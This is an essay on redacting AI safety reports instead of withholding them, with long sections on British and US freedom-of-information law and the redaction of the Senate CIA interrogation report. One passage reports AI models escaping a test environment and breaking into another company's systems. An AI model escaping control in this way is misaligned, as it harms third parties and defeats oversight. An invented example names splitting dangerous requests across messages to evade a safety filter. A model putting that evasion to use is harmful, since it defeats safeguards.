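# Redacting sensitive AI safety documents instead of withholding them

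## What redaction is and what it has to decide

Redaction means taking chosen passages out of a document and releasing the rest. Withholding keeps the whole document from the public. Archives, courts and intelligence agencies have had to choose between the two for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems now face the same choice. These companies publish long documents about what their models can do, how they tested them and what could go wrong. Some of the detail that belongs in such a document would help a reader misuse the model or break into the company's systems, and some would mainly help a competitor.

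Britain's National Archives, in its *Redaction Toolkit*, describes redaction as separating what an authority can disclose from what it cannot, whether by blocking out single words or by removing whole pages. The editor works on a copy, leaving the original intact, and must remove the text from the copy permanently. The Vermont State Archives & Records Administration (2018), in *Redaction*, quotes an international standard that defines the practice as "permanent removal of information within a document". The National Archives points out that British law gives people a right to information rather than to documents. This is the basic case for redacting, since a secret in one paragraph doesn't justify withholding the rest of the document.

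### The documents and what developers want to protect

A safety framework is a developer's standing plan for catastrophic risks. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes it as an explanation of how a developer evaluates those risks. These plans commonly include the conditions under which the developer would stop deploying or developing a model, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests AI models independently of their makers.

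A system card comes out with a particular model and describes its properties and risks. Many people still use the older name "model card", and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the two overlap in practice. A risk report is closer to an argument. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months. The company has to reason from its models' capabilities and its safeguards to an overall level of risk, then explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

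An incident report reconstructs something that went wrong. In July and August 2026, for example, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes that investigation and the terms on which its findings were released.

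How much a redaction damages a document depends on the type of document. A safety framework consists largely of commitments, and each still makes sense if the one next to it is removed. A risk report has premises and a conclusion, so removing one premise can undermine pages of unredacted text.

Anthropic gives four example grounds for redacting a risk report: legal compliance (including contracts with third parties), intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Public safety covers both instructions or attack prompts, which would help someone misuse a model, and details of the company's defences, which would help someone steal the model or get round its safeguards. Outside evaluators also have secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of held-out test sets, which are questions that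 evaluators keep from developers so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

Anthropic does not list embarrassment as a ground for redaction, but it says its list is incomplete. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a firmer rule for reports by outside evaluators working inside AI companies. According to Charnock and colleagues, the developer could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The rules for the OpenAI investigation were looser and let the company redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms.

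### Between full release and full withholding

The most familiar method is marked redaction, where the reader can see where the editor removed text. A good mark also includes a reason. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version of a risk report and aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that many justifications will be very general.

Replacement text puts a summary or vaguer wording where the passage stood. The National Archives suggests a summary when an editor would otherwise have to black out a large part of a document. The reader learns more from replacement text than from a black bar, but has to trust whoever wrote the summary.

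Silent omission leaves information out with no sign that it is missing. Not every omission needs a marker, but one that would have changed the reader's mind does. Readers of an unmarked document can do little except presume that it has no such omissions. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents at length, found Anthropic's August 2026 risk report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

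A developer or reviewer can also disclose that a document has been redacted without marking each place. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four AI companies. It removed some supporting context and gave a general assurance that, except where noted, it had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. This is much better than saying nothing, because METR has put its reputation behind that assurance, but readers still can't tell which paragraphs are missing context.

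Restricted access means showing the full text to selected readers under conditions. Several developers already share evaluation details with bodies such as national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew partly on a version with five passages that the public version lacked. The public can therefore read the opinion of a reviewer who saw those passages, though not the passages themselves.

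Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, arranges such options on a ladder with four levels: public release, public release with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release, in which the developer announces the restriction now and publishes the material once the danger has fallen. Several levels can apply to a single document. For example, a developer might redact a passage, show that passage to a reviewer, and set a date for releasing it.

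Full withholding also has degrees. A company can keep an outside assessment secret but announce that it took place. Charnock and colleagues criticise this option because readers may mistake participation for a clean result. British authorities may sometimes refuse even to confirm that they hold a document.

### The order of decisions

To make a sound decision, the editor first names the interest that needs protecting, such as public safety or a supplier's confidential data. The editor then describes the harm, including how publication would lead to it, and judges how likely that chain of events is. Britain's information regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks public authorities for the same three things in *The prejudice test*. Together they make up a harm test, under which an authority may withhold a passage only if releasing it would damage a named interest, or would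 be likely to. (British law calls the damage "prejudice".) Trivial damage and remote possibilities of damage do not count.

The editor then looks for the smallest passage that causes the harm. The National Archives tells editors to leave the rest of a sentence in place if only one or two of its words are secret, unless the rest gives those words away. It gives the example of a document that mentions reports from "overt sources" in one paragraph and "covert sources" in the next. A reader who sees the first phrase could guess the second, so the editor has to black out both. The length of a gap can also be a clue. The mosaic argument is that harmless pieces of information can become harmful when someone puts them together, which extends the worry from the neighbouring paragraph to everything else a reader might know.

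The next step is the public interest balance, which weighs the harm against what the public gains from knowing, so a dangerous passage can still deserve publication. The balance can be harder to predict when several exemptions apply. The UK Supreme Court ruled on 23 July 2025 that decision-makers may consider the factors under several exemptions cumulatively, as the ICO notes in *The public interest test*. On that reading, a slight security worry and a slight commercial worry might together justify a removal that neither could justify alone.

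The last step is to read what remains as someone who hasn't seen the original would. A Council of Europe recommendation asks authorities to release the remainder of a partly secret document and to mark omissions clearly. The Council's later convention lets an authority refuse partial access if the omissions would leave the document misleading or meaningless, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Records lawyers in the United States use the term "segregability" when discussing a related problem, whether the releasable parts can be separated from the protected ones and still make sense.

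Redaction that leaves a text misleading seems worse than redaction that leaves it meaningless, because readers notice nonsense but not a smooth paragraph that leads them to the wrong conclusion.

An organisation can sometimes address the risks of releasing a document without withholding all of it. In one British case, the Food Standards Agency refused to release information about a review of safe cooking times for burgers, arguing in part that newspapers would misrepresent it. According to the ICO, the Information Commissioner rejected this argument because the agency could have published a statement putting the information in context.

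Anthropic calls a risk report "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. A removal with that effect is a material redaction, whatever its length. Removing a single number may therefore be material even when removing ten pages is not.

Navaie proposes a signed form for each restriction on a piece of AI safety research. The form covers who could misuse the material, how plausible and how large the harm is, whether a milder measure would do, which level of the ladder applies, and when to review the decision. It has no separate entry for the public interest or for whether the remaining text still makes sense. Its review date does improve on the six steps above, since a security hole that justifies a redaction in March may be fixed by June.

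A class exemption covers a whole type of information, with no test of whether releasing it would cause harm. The standard British example is legal professional privilege, the confidentiality between lawyer and client. According to *Awareness Guidance No 4* (2004), an authority need not show that releasing a particular piece of legal advice would hurt anyone, on the assumption that even trivial disclosures might undermine the relationship. The public interest balance still applies to this exemption, but not to absolute exemptions.

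Real lists often mix the two kinds. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) publishes the numbered grounds for keeping old government records classified. One ground is serious harm to relations with a foreign government, and another covers formally named or numbered war plans that remain in effect. Anthropic's grounds are also mixed. The public safety ground covers information that someone "could" exploit to cause harm, which is a harm test with a low bar. The intellectual property ground covers technical details of models and training methods as a category, so a company relying on it does not have to explain what a rival would do with them.

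### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to publish the following paragraph from a model evaluation. The paragraph, the model, the supplier and all the figures are invented.

> We tested how well the model helps with hazardous laboratory work. It completed 31 of 50 tasks, against 12 for its predecessor. Halden Labs wrote the tasks, which are unpublished, and two biologists marked each answer without knowing which model had written it. Our filter blocked 96 per cent of dangerous requests, but only 58 per cent when testers split a request across several messages. Training took 4 × 10²⁶ operations, twice as many as for the predecessor. We conclude that, with its filter in place, the model adds little to the risk of serious misuse.

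The test result stays because it is the most important finding in the paragraph for the public, and an attacker learns from it only that the model may be worth trying, not how to use it. The result is bad news for the developer, but that is not a reason to remove it.

The sentence on the test method also stays, except for the supplier's name if a contract protects it. Outsiders need the rest to judge the quality of the tests, even if it feels technical and proprietary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations because existing reports often give outsiders too little information to do this. The test tasks need protecting, since they soon stop working as a test once published, but this sentence doesn't include any of them.

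The sentence on the filter is the hard one to redact. The interest at stake is public safety. A reader could try the trick the afternoon it was published, and harm is likely until the developer fixes the filter. Only the closing clause, about splitting a request across several messages, is dangerous, and the two percentages do not reveal the method. The editor also has to search the rest of the document, because a remark elsewhere about retraining the filter to read whole conversations would also reveal the method.

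The developer's interest in withholding the training compute figure is commercial. Under a class exemption for training details, the developer could redact the figure without further justification. Under a harm test, the developer would have to explain how a rival could profit from it, and that explanation fails if rivals can already estimate the number. If they can't, the developer can redact the figure without much loss, because the argument about misuse doesn't depend on it.

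The conclusion contains nothing sensitive and stays. Now consider what happens if a nervous editor ignores the search for the smallest passage and blacks out everything between the result and the conclusion:

> When we tested how well the model could help with hazardous laboratory work, it completed 31 of 50 tasks, compared with 12 for its predecessor. ██████████ We conclude that, with its filter in place, the model adds little to the risk of serious misuse.

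The remaining words are all original, but the paragraph no longer holds together. Readers learn that the score has more than doubled and that the developer says the risk is small, with nothing to connect the two. The black bar covers the finding that split requests got past the filter 42 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for dangerous requests in general. Some of the missing evidence therefore counts against the developer's conclusion, and an expert who saw it might reject that conclusion outright. Readers can see from the bar that something was removed, but not which way the evidence pointed.

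A careful version removes two details and replaces a third, with the new wording in italics:

> We tested whether the model could help with hazardous laboratory work. It completed 31 of 50 tasks, while its predecessor completed 12. ██████ (supplier's name, contract) wrote the tasks, which are unpublished, and two biologists marked each answer without knowing which model had written it. Our filter blocked 96 per cent of dangerous requests, but only 58 per cent *when testers used an evasion method that needs no technical skill; we will describe the method once we have fixed the filter*. Training took ██████ (compute figures, trade secret). We conclude that the model, with its filter in place, adds little to the risk of serious misuse.

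Readers can now see what the conclusion rests on, and many will doubt it. The phrase about technical skill is the one an editor and a security team would probably argue over. It encourages attackers a little, but without it readers cannot tell whether amateurs could exploit the weakness or only experts could, and the judgement about misuse depends on that. Readers also have to take the developer's word that the phrase is fair, unless an outsider has compared it with the original.

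## How US records law separates what can be released

Readers of the invented paragraph about the filter had to trust the developer's replacement text unless an outsider had compared it with the original. Under the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA), a federal judge can often be that outsider. Anyone may ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and a requester who thinks it has withheld too much can sue. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, the judge generally decides the matter afresh, and the agency must justify the withholding.

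FOIA doesn't bind private companies, so it covers an AI developer's documents only after the developer has given them to an agency. But American courts have worked for more than fifty years on how much of a partly secret document the public should get and what an agency must prove to withhold the rest.

### The Amchitka papers

In July 1971 a Washington newspaper reported that President Nixon had received conflicting advice about an underground nuclear test due that autumn. The government planned to explode a five-megaton warhead under Amchitka, in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Cannikin and the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971). Representative Patsy Mink sent the President a telegram asking for the recommendations. When that failed, she and 32 House colleagues sued under FOIA.

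*EPA v. Mink*, a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned ten documents. One, an environmental impact statement, was already public. The government withheld six others, all stamped Secret or Top Secret, on national security grounds, and the last three as internal advice. One of those three, a letter from the Council on Environmental Quality, had also once carried a Top Secret stamp, but the government conceded that officials had stamped it only because they were going to attach it to a secret report.

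The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many FOIA cases, had disapproved of such "secrecy by association" in *Mink v. EPA* (1971). It told the trial judge to read the classified documents in private and release any non-secret parts that would keep their meaning on their own.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1973. FOIA's first exemption then covered matters that an executive order required officials to keep secret for defence or foreign policy reasons. The Court held that Congress had left it to the President and his officials to decide what needed to be secret. If a senior official swore that a document was classified and nobody disputed it, a judge could not search the document for harmless passages. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote that Congress had provided no way to challenge a decision to stamp a document secret, "however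 cynical, myopic, or even corrupt" that decision was.

Only parts of the papers seem to have been secret. Plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit to stop the test had already won the release of portions of two of the six classified documents. That lawsuit did not stop the test, which the government carried out on 6 November 1971, the day the Supreme Court refused to block it. The ruling on the papers therefore came far too late to inform the argument about whether to go ahead.

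The Court was much more willing to split up the three unclassified documents. FOIA's fifth exemption protects internal advice so that officials can speak frankly to each other. The Court held that an agency must still release the facts in an advisory memorandum if it can separate them without exposing the advice. An agency could try to prove its case with a detailed affidavit, or by showing the judge one representative document, so a judge would not automatically inspect all the documents in private.

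### The 1974 amendments

Congress was already looking into how agencies handled requests. Witnesses at hearings between 1972 and 1974 described a "contamination tactic": officials put exempt and releasable papers in the same folder, then refused to spend resources on sorting them. *Veto Battle 30 Years Ago Set Freedom of Information Norms* (Lopez, Blanton and colleagues, 2004) recounts how Congress responded to both this tactic and the *Mink* decision.

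Congress gave judges power to inspect classified documents and check that officials had classified them properly, although it expected judges to give substantial weight to the agency's view. It also added a sentence to the Freedom of Information Act that applies to every exemption: "Any reasonably segregable portion of a record shall be provided" to the requester after the agency deletes the exempt portions.

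President Gerald Ford vetoed the bill in October 1974. He was willing to let courts inspect classified documents, but wanted them to uphold any classification that had a reasonable basis. Congress overrode the veto in November, by 371 votes to 31 in the House and 65 to 27 in the Senate.

### The list of withholdings

A right to the separable parts of a document does little for a requester if only the agency knows what the document contains. She cannot argue about passages she has never read, and a judge who reads them in private does so without hearing her side.

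The D.C. Circuit had addressed this problem in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which the government made sweeping claims under several exemptions covering many hundreds of pages. The court proposed a system of "itemizing and indexing" (quoted in the Department of Justice's guide), in which the agency has to tie each reason for withholding to the part of the document it covers. Lawyers call the resulting list a *Vaughn* index.

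A later dispute shows the difference between a poor list and a usable one. Mead Data Central, a legal database company, asked the Air Force for papers about a computerised legal research system. The Air Force, which had been negotiating with West Publishing for a licence to use that company's copyrighted material, withheld seven documents. Its first letter described them very briefly. One entry identified a document only as an undated memo with the subject "West Negotiations".

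After Mead Data sued, the Air Force supplied fuller entries. One described an undated, unsigned memorandum in which its Patents Division told Air Force policymakers about the offers and counter-offers in the talks with West. In *Mead Data Central, Inc. v. United States Department of the Air Force* (1977), the D.C. Circuit found these entries detailed enough for Mead Data to argue about whether the exemptions applied.

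The list therefore helped, but Mead Data had to sue to get a proper one. The judges said that the same purpose should guide agencies before anyone sues, but they did not hold the Air Force's earlier failure against it. They also accepted that an agency need not explain in so much detail that it reveals the secret.

A *Vaughn* index is separate from the marks on the released document. Congress added rules on marking in 2007, according to the Department of Justice's *Procedural Requirements*. Agencies must generally show how much they deleted and under which exemption, and must do so at the place of the deletion where technically feasible.

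### Share and distribution

In *Mead Data*, the Air Force also told the trial court that it could not reasonably separate any factual portions from the seven documents, but did not explain why. The trial judge read the documents, which totaled fewer than 30 pages, and agreed.

The D.C. Circuit found that the Air Force and the judge had both wrongly treated offers exchanged with West as part of the Air Force's internal deliberations, even though West knew what the two sides had offered. The judge's reading of the documents did not correct the error because he shared the agency's mistaken idea of what was exempt. The appeals court also worried that, in general, such review adds another layer of secret decision-making that the requester cannot challenge.

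Judge Carl McGowan dissented. He argued that even a bare list of offers could reveal strategy, because a negotiator might make an offer he expects the other side to refuse in order to set up a later one. This resembles the British example of "overt" and "covert" sources. McGowan did not object, however, to requiring agencies in general to report on segregability in more detail.

The majority applied the rule that an agency must release the non-exempt parts of a document unless they are "inextricably intertwined" with the exempt parts. An agency that relies on this exception has to give its reasons. It should also state what proportion of the document is non-exempt and how that material is spread through it.

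The court gave the example of a document in which only ten per cent of the material is non-exempt and is scattered line by line. A court might then accept that separating it would take a lot of work and produce "an essentially meaningless set of words and phrases". If a large proportion is non-exempt and comes in logically related groups, the agency needs much stronger proof, whether it objects to the work or argues that the harmless parts would indirectly reveal the secret ones.

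The court expected most cases to fall between these extremes and warned against treating its suggestions as a formula, so ten per cent is not a threshold. The distribution of the releasable material matters as much as its quantity, since an agency could easily release ten per cent of a report if that material formed a single chapter. A court may decline to make an agency pick out disjointed words that carry little or no information, but it cannot let the agency withhold information because the court thinks it would be of little value to the requester.

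In the over-redacted version of the invented evaluation, most of the text under the black bar was releasable and came in whole clauses that made sense. Under these rules, a developer that had to describe the text in those terms would struggle to justify redacting it.

By the early 1990s the D.C. Circuit was enforcing the rule more strictly. In *The "Reasonable Segregation" Obligation* (1993), the Department of Justice described four recent cases in which the court had found too little evidence that agencies had complied. In one, a requester had asked for two manuals on enforcing obscenity laws. The FBI released most of its manual, but the Department's Criminal Division withheld large sections of the other without explaining why it could not separate any part of them. In another case, the court also demanded specific findings on segregability for each withheld document, even though the documents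 concerned foreign relations and international terrorism and the government had claimed national security.

The Department of Justice drew from these cases three levels of obligation:

- Officials who process a request must separate and release what they can, whether or not anyone sues.
- An agency that ends up in court must supply evidence that it did this, as well as evidence that its exemptions apply.
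- A trial judge who rules for the agency must make an express finding on segregability. An appeals court can reverse a judgment that lacks one.

The Department also told agencies to concentrate on the "informational value" of what they could release, unless separating it would impose significant costs. A company that voluntarily publishes a redacted safety report does roughly the work that FOIA assigns to processing officials. But unless a law or contract provides otherwise, nobody above the company's editor can demand the evidence or make the finding.

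### Foreseeable harm

An agency can show that a passage falls within an exemption without showing that its release would hurt anyone. In *Mead Data*, the D.C. Circuit reviewed the choice to withhold exempt material only for abuse of discretion. It accepted the Air Force's general explanation that disclosure would stop staff from giving candid opinions. Attorneys general later told agencies, as a matter of policy, to look for foreseeable harm before withholding exempt material.

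Congress turned this policy into law in 2016. An agency may now withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. When it cannot release a whole record, it must consider releasing part of it. According to *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, a guide by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supports journalists, Congress worried most about overuse of the exemption for internal advice. In its report, a Senate committee ruled out "speculative or abstract fears" and fear of embarrassment as reasons for secrecy.

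The same organisation brought the case that interpreted the rule in most detail, *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (D.C. Circuit, 2021). An agency that wants to protect internal advice must explain how disclosure "would", not merely "could", impair its deliberations. It must show why releasing that particular type of material, about that particular decision, would impede such deliberations in future. Anthropic's public safety ground sets a lower standard because it uses "could".

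US courts have rejected explanations of harm that were too general. The Environmental Protection Agency claimed that release would "discourage open and frank discussion", and a New York court ordered it to be more specific. An agency in the Commerce Department released hundreds of pages of heavily redacted emails, but its general statement about the free exchange of information also failed to justify the redactions. Customs and Border Protection wrote that disclosure would "undermine the attorney-client privilege". A court agreed that the privilege itself went a long way towards showing harm, but still wanted an explanation. British law, by contrast, treats legal advice as a class exemption.

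An agency could use any of these sentences in a letter about a completely different document. The Department of Homeland Security gave a better explanation for withholding the size of the President's Secret Service detail. A court accepted that disclosure would create foreseeable risks for the agents and the people they protect, since it is easy to see how an attacker would use the number.

In the invented filter example, a bare statement that disclosure "could undermine safety" would not be enough under this approach, but the explanation that the trick works until the developer fixes the filter probably would be.

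Courts let agencies group similar records and explain the harm for each group instead of for every line. The application of the harm rule also varies between exemptions. For law enforcement techniques, several trial judges have required no further analysis where the agency has already had to show a risk that someone would use the information to get around the law. But in *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2024), the D.C. Circuit confirmed that the harm rule applies to Exemption 8, which covers bank supervision records, and that the rule imposes a meaningful burden of its own.

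Congress did not add a public interest test like the British one, so under this rule an agency that has shown a specific harm does not also have to weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure.

The Department of Justice announced in *OIP Issues Guidance on the Presumption of Openness and Foreseeable Harm Standard* (2023) that denial letters should explain the basis for withholding and acknowledge that the agency has considered foreseeable harm. The explanation is the useful part, because the acknowledgement can easily become boilerplate.

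### What companies give to agencies

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from someone outside the government. An agency would naturally use this exemption if a journalist asked for an unredacted safety report that an AI company had handed over.

Courts used to ask whether releasing commercial information would cause substantial competitive harm, a test from the 1974 case *National Parks*. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Such information now counts as confidential, without a showing of competitive harm, at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

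If Exemption 4 protects confidentiality itself, any release causes the relevant harm, and the 2016 harm rule has almost no effect. A federal court in northern California took this view in 2019, in a case against the Defense Department. Other trial courts, including one in the same district, have required agencies to show harm to the company's business or a similar interest.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, rejected the confidentiality reading in *Seife v. Food & Drug Administration* (2022). It reasoned that Congress had passed the 2016 rule for information that falls within an exemption but would do no harm if released. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press lists the Second Circuit as the only federal appeals court to have decided which interest Exemption 4 protects.

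This reading better explains what Congress did, but it does not require the agency to show much. In the Second Circuit, the government won by showing that disclosure would benefit the company's competitors. The court treated that benefit as harm to the company and did not require a measurable loss of economic value.

Suppose the invented developer had given its training compute figure to an agency that promised to keep it private. Under the California court's reading, the agency could redact the figure without explaining any harm from release. Under the Second Circuit's reading, it would also have to explain what a rival would gain. If the developer had blacked out the figure in its own public report, that would probably be evidence that it treats the figure as private.

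### The cost of reading line by line

Ford's veto message, *Vetoing H.R. 12471, Amend Freedom of Information Act* (1974), contains an early version of the agencies' main practical objection. Ford feared that the FBI and other investigators would have to prove harm to a court for each paragraph of each document, when requests sometimes involved hundreds of thousands of documents. The agencies did not have enough trained staff for a "line-by-line examination", he wrote, and could not get more. The bill also gave agencies only ten days to respond to a request.

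In *Mead Data*, the D.C. Circuit admitted that its requirements would add significantly to agencies' costs. It said an agency could avoid those costs by releasing the material, since FOIA permits agencies to withhold exempt information but does not generally require them to. If an agency would rather release a passage than pay to justify withholding it, its reason for secrecy was probably not very compelling.

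This answer works well when the secret belongs to the agency. It works much less well for a private person's medical details or a supplier's trade secret, which an agency should not publish just to save a week's work. The seven documents in *Mead Data* were also far shorter than the files that worried Ford.

The court's more practical suggestions are a better answer to the objection. An agency can describe a long document section by section. A judge can then check the agency's descriptions against a random sample of the withheld documents. This gives officials a reason to describe every document accurately, and no one has to check every page.

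How hard it is to separate sensitive material also depends on who does it and when. FOIA officials often work through old files whose writers never expected the public to read them. A company writing a risk report for publication can put the sensitive details in their own paragraphs or an annex from the start, so it has much less reason to complain that they are hard to separate.

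## Partial declassification and the Senate report on CIA interrogation

US officials who write classified documents already have to plan for someone separating the secret parts later. If only a small part of a document is secret, they should, whenever practicable, put that part in a classified addendum or write a version that more people can read. This rule comes from *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which sets out the system for classifying national security information. The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the federal government.

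Under the order, an official may classify information only if its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the official can identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt, the information stays unclassified. Officials may not use classification to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare anyone embarrassment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), they don't have to write down the expected damage when they classify something, but they must be able to explain it in writing if someone later challenges the decision or asks for the information.

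### Marks on each paragraph

The writer of a classified document marks the start of each portion, usually a paragraph, with a symbol: (TS) for Top Secret, (S) for Secret, (C) for Confidential or (U) for Unclassified. Titles, tables and charts get their own symbols. The whole document takes the level of its most highly classified portion, so a forty-page report with one Secret paragraph is Secret even if the rest is Unclassified. The other paragraphs keep their (U), so a reviewer can see at once that they are candidates for release.

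This makes partial release easier, because someone who knew the subject has already roughly sorted the material. But a whole paragraph is marked (S) even if only one phrase in it is secret, and the reviewer still has to find that phrase. An agency that wants to skip the marks needs a temporary waiver from ISOO, which will not ordinarily accept administrative burden alone as a reason.

### Lists of protected facts

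A classification guide lists which facts about a subject officials must protect, and how highly and for how long to classify each one. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, counted more than two thousand such guides in use when Obama signed the order.

A declassification guide tells people reviewing older records which facts they may release and which must stay secret. Records of permanent historical value normally lose their classification after 25 years. To protect a specific fact for longer, an agency generally has to list it in a guide and get an appeals panel to approve the guide. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic declassification* rules, each entry must be precise enough for a reviewer to recognise the fact, and the agency cannot exempt a general category of information.

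Anthropic's intellectual property ground would fail that requirement because it covers a whole category. An AI company could list precisely which facts it will protect before it starts drafting a risk report. Its editors would then have less freedom to label a bad result sensitive after reading it. People may keep applying such a list after the reasons for it have gone, so agencies must review their guides at least every five years.

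### Asking for a review

A member of the public can ask an agency to review a particular classified document for release, as an alternative to a FOIA request. The agency has a year to decide. It must read the document line by line, make reasonable efforts to release the declassified portions that form "a coherent segment", and give a specific reason for each redaction.

Agencies must redact these documents instead of withholding them in full, unless redaction would clearly distort their overall meaning or informational value. This exception addresses the danger that a redacted version will read smoothly but mislead. It also gives agencies an incentive to claim distortion, because they can then withhold the whole document.

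A requester who disagrees can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel's members represent the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. The CIA can add a voting member when the panel discusses CIA information. All the members come from within the government, but most work outside the agency that wants to keep the secret. Only the President can overturn the panel's decisions. An earlier order let the Director of Central Intelligence block declassification, but Obama ended that power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*.

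The panel is slow. It had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, and ISOO attributed over half of them to agencies that had missed their own deadlines. Many of the people who filed those appeals had never received a first decision. New procedures let the panel send such cases back to the agencies and look for rulings that would settle several appeals at once.

A requester who chooses FOIA can go to court instead, where a judge can review both the classification and segregability.

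The order also includes a weak public interest test. Officials presume that properly classified information needs protection, but "in some exceptional cases" they may release it because the public interest outweighs the damage. The head of the agency or a senior official there decides, and the provision gives nobody a right to court review. When a document describes an agency's own misconduct, the decision may therefore fall to the official with the most to lose from publication.

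### The mosaic argument

Marking paragraphs separately makes sense only if a reviewer can judge them separately. According to the mosaic argument, a reviewer can't always do this, because several paragraphs marked unclassified (U) might reveal a secret when read together.

The order addresses this problem through "classification by compilation." An official may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the harm test and that the individual items do not reveal. The writer still marks each portion (U), but marks the whole document as classified and adds instructions on when the portions are classified in combination and when they are not.

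Suppose one paragraph of a report mentions that an informant attended a meeting in March, and another mentions that three people attended, two of them American diplomats. A reader can identify the informant only by combining the two paragraphs. The argument is sound here because an editor can state the harmful conclusion and show how a reader would reach it. The editor can then remove one of the two details, keeping the one readers need more. Removing the detail about who attended doesn't protect anyone if a newspaper has already printed the guest list.

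The Supreme Court accepted a broader version of the argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted to know who had done research for MKULTRA, a CIA programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names as intelligence sources, relying on a 1947 statute instead of the classification rules. It also let the agency withhold the names of institutions, because an informed observer could use them to identify the researchers.

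That inference is as easy to state as the one about the March meeting. But the Court went further and told judges to give great deference to the Director of Central Intelligence, reasoning that he could see the whole picture and they could not. A judge who follows that advice may never ask the Director to explain what he sees.

Appeals courts later disagreed about how broadly the argument applies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government closed a class of deportation hearings to the public, arguing that terrorists could combine individually harmless details from them into something useful. The Sixth Circuit rejected the blanket closure in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), partly because the same reasoning could close any hearing. The Third Circuit upheld the closure the same year in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*.

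The Sixth Circuit's worry applies equally to documents. Nobody knows everything a foreign intelligence service has collected, so nobody can prove that a given sentence would reveal nothing when combined with what the service already has. An editor who had to prove this before releasing a sentence could never release any. The argument would even count against carefully redacted documents, since the more text an editor keeps, the more information an adversary can combine.

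Agencies can fairly reply that they know about pieces of information outsiders have never seen, and that explaining an inference in public would reveal it. This is a good reason to explain the inference privately to a judge or a reviewer with a security clearance, but it doesn't justify withholding a passage when the agency can't describe any particular inference. This test will miss some harmful combinations because nobody thought of them in time, and a government that releases anything has to accept some of that risk.

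### The Senate's summary

In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee and the White House spent four months arguing about which passages of a summary the public could read. The summary covered the committee's study of how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after the 2001 attacks. When the summary came out, Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, said in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014) that the CIA had held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad and had used coercive techniques that in some cases amounted to torture.

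The committee's staff had reviewed more than 6.3 million pages of records and written a study of 6,700 pages, with a summary of about 500. In April 2014 the committee voted 12 to 3 to declassify and release the summary. It sent the summary to the White House, which returned it on 1 August with about 15 per cent blacked out.

James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, led the review. In *DNI Clapper Statement on the Minimal Redactions to Senate RDI Report*, Clapper (2014) pointed out that officials had declassified more than 85 per cent of the text and that half of the redactions were in footnotes. He wrote that the redactions were meant to protect sensitive classified information and that the public would still get "a full view" of the report.

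Feinstein saw "significant redactions" and put the release on hold the same day (Roll Call, *Feinstein Reviewing Redactions in Senate Torture Report*, 2014). Four days later she described a material redaction, saying in a statement that the cuts "eliminate or obscure key facts that support the report's findings and conclusions" (reprinted in Bennett, *Senator Feinstein*, 2014). In a remark quoted by the blog emptywheel (2014), her colleague Martin Heinrich made the same point by inviting people to try reading a novel with 15 per cent of the words missing.

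The CIA denied obstructing publication. Its spokesman, Trapani, told The Intercept (2014) that the August version was "85 percent unredacted", that the agency was working diligently on Feinstein's concerns and that it expected the report to come out. Both sides used the same figure. Losing 15 per cent of the text, about one word in seven, could be tolerable or disastrous depending on which words were removed.

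Redacting the footnotes Clapper mentioned could leave accusations in the report without the evidence for them. The committee had not interviewed CIA staff itself and relied on the agency's own records, which the study cited in thousands of footnotes. Feinstein described those records as the factual basis for the study's conclusions.

### The evidence about what worked

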